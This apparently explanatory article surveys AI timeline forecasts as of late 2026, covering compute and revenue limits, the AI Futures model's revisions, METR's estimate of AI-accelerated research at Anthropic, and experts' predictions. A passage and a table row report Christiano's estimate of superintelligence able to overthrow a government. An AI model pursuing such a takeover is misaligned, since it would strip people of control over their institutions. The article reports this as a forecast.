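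So far, there is little sign of this slowdown in spending. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about triple its 2025 budget, which is faster growth than the trend Epoch AI expected to slow. This isn't strong evidence against the argument, because much of what companies are opening now was planned years ago, and the longest lead times apply to investments larger than any single company has yet made.

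The leading developers also have limited room to grow by taking a larger share of new chips. A small company can double its compute every few months this way. But Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies can at most triple their combined share, and after that they depend on the growth of chip production.

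### How revenue growth might slow

In 2025, Erdil approached the question through revenue because he saw no benchmark that measures progress towards automating all remote work. He first estimated the value of that work, starting from US jobs that can be done from home, which pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide, but he lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level.

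If revenue kept growing exponentially, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had grown by a fairly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take about 250 years. Erdil thought this was far too pessimistic and chose a curve between the two, where the growth rate falls about 30% with every doubling.

Even this fairly mild slowdown has a large effect. At a steady rate of one doubling a year, seven doublings take seven years. If the first takes a year and each one after that takes 1.43 times as long as the one before (1/0.7), the seven take 26 years.

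Erdil cited the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. His median estimate was that AI would automate remote work in 20 years, but he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

He also compared the computing power of the world's AI chips with that of human brains. He expects AI systems to need at least as much computing power as the people they replace, because computers have the smallest advantage at the tasks that evolution shaped us to do well. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, against roughly 10^25 for all human brains. If chips keep getting cheaper and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, AI will have about ten times the computing power of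 all human brains in 20 years. The agreement with his revenue forecast is only partly reassuring, because estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain and the $10 trillion is a guess.

Extrapolating revenue can also give a much shorter forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from December 2025, put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would pass Erdil's $20 trillion in about five years. The forecasters gave this extrapolation some weight, but pointed out that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off. AI might be the exception, because in principle it can do any kind of work.

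### AI systems as researchers

In all these arguments for a slowdown, the inputs to research are people and chips. If AI systems do the research, each better model improves the whole workforce at once, and the inputs could keep growing after investment levels off.

The AI Futures Model, a forecast described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, includes both effects. The forecasters project a leading developer's compute and human staff, with both growing more slowly in later years. They combine these with the work of AI systems to calculate how fast algorithms improve, and so how fast effective compute grows. They then use METR's trend to estimate what AI can do at each level of effective compute. More capable AI contributes more to research, which feeds back into the next step of the calculation.

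AI contributes in two ways. Better coding lets researchers run experiments sooner, but this helps less as the project runs short of compute for them. Better *research taste*, the ability to choose and interpret experiments well, makes each experiment more valuable. The model therefore has two main milestones. One is an *automated coder*, which is good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. The other is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can do all AI research without people.

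Taking limits on inputs seriously made the forecast much later. An earlier version, published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the automated coder. The December version gave December 2031.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | about 1 year later |
| Smaller speedup from AI research before the milestone, partly because of diminishing returns | about 2 years later |
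| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | about 1 year later |

At the time, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. They still expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

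But during 2026 the forecasts moved earlier. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They made it depend less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They also added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Their dates became slightly earlier.

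### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites two figures that AI companies have published on their own use of AI. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

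These figures measure how much researchers use AI, but not how much faster they make progress. Wiblin points out that improvements get harder to find, so a company might need a great deal of AI help just to keep up its old pace. Measuring the pace itself is more informative.

Between August and October 2026, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on models, computing and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess is right, AI already contributes enough to research to matter for forecasts.

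The estimate is rather fragile. It relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

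The AI Futures forecasters nevertheless changed their minds sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed 80% of a 90% speedup in progress to AI, and so calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

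Several forecasting methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. Most of the other methods extended a recent trend, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own data. Extending a trend from one unusually fast year also extrapolates by calendar time, so it has the same weakness as extrapolating from the slow decades. But AI-driven research, unlike a temporary surge in spending, gives a reason to expect the fast trend to continue.

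If the forecasts for 2027 are right, the limits on money, power and chips will arrive too late to prevent AI from taking over AI research. What happens next depends on whether the AI systems doing that research can keep speeding up progress with a nearly fixed stock of chips. Forecasters call this a *software-only singularity*, and it requires returns to software research to stay high enough as the easy improvements run out.

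### Where forecasters stood in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) to take at least most of a decade. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks it will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel bases much of his reasoning on mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve school competition problems, and in 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. It did so by searching persistently and connecting ideas from different areas, but showed little sign that it could ask deep questions of its own. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work and can test whether a new one does, while mathematicians want to understand things. Much of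 the progress in deep learning required little new theory.

This is a good answer to Erdil's objection that a researcher's job is too messy to automate soon, but it doesn't settle his other objection, that research needs compute for experiments. Checking a finished proof takes little compute, but finding out whether an idea works at scale may require training a large model. AI could produce thousands of promising ideas that companies don't have enough chips to test.

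In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who made a well-known earlier forecast, considered what would happen if faster AI research produced AI that sped up research further. A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano was less certain, but still gave a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year.

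Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains more sceptical. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion in which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in one, and puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

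| Forecaster | Event | Estimate in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all AI research without people | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | one in three within a year, absent any slowdown |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
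| Kokotajlo | intelligence explosion giving AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | intelligence explosion giving AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |

Erdil's dates have moved closer too. In April 2025 his median for automating remote work was about 2045, and he now gives 2040 for full automation. He and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough for the world to need a plan. They also made predictions that people can check fairly soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI by then to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
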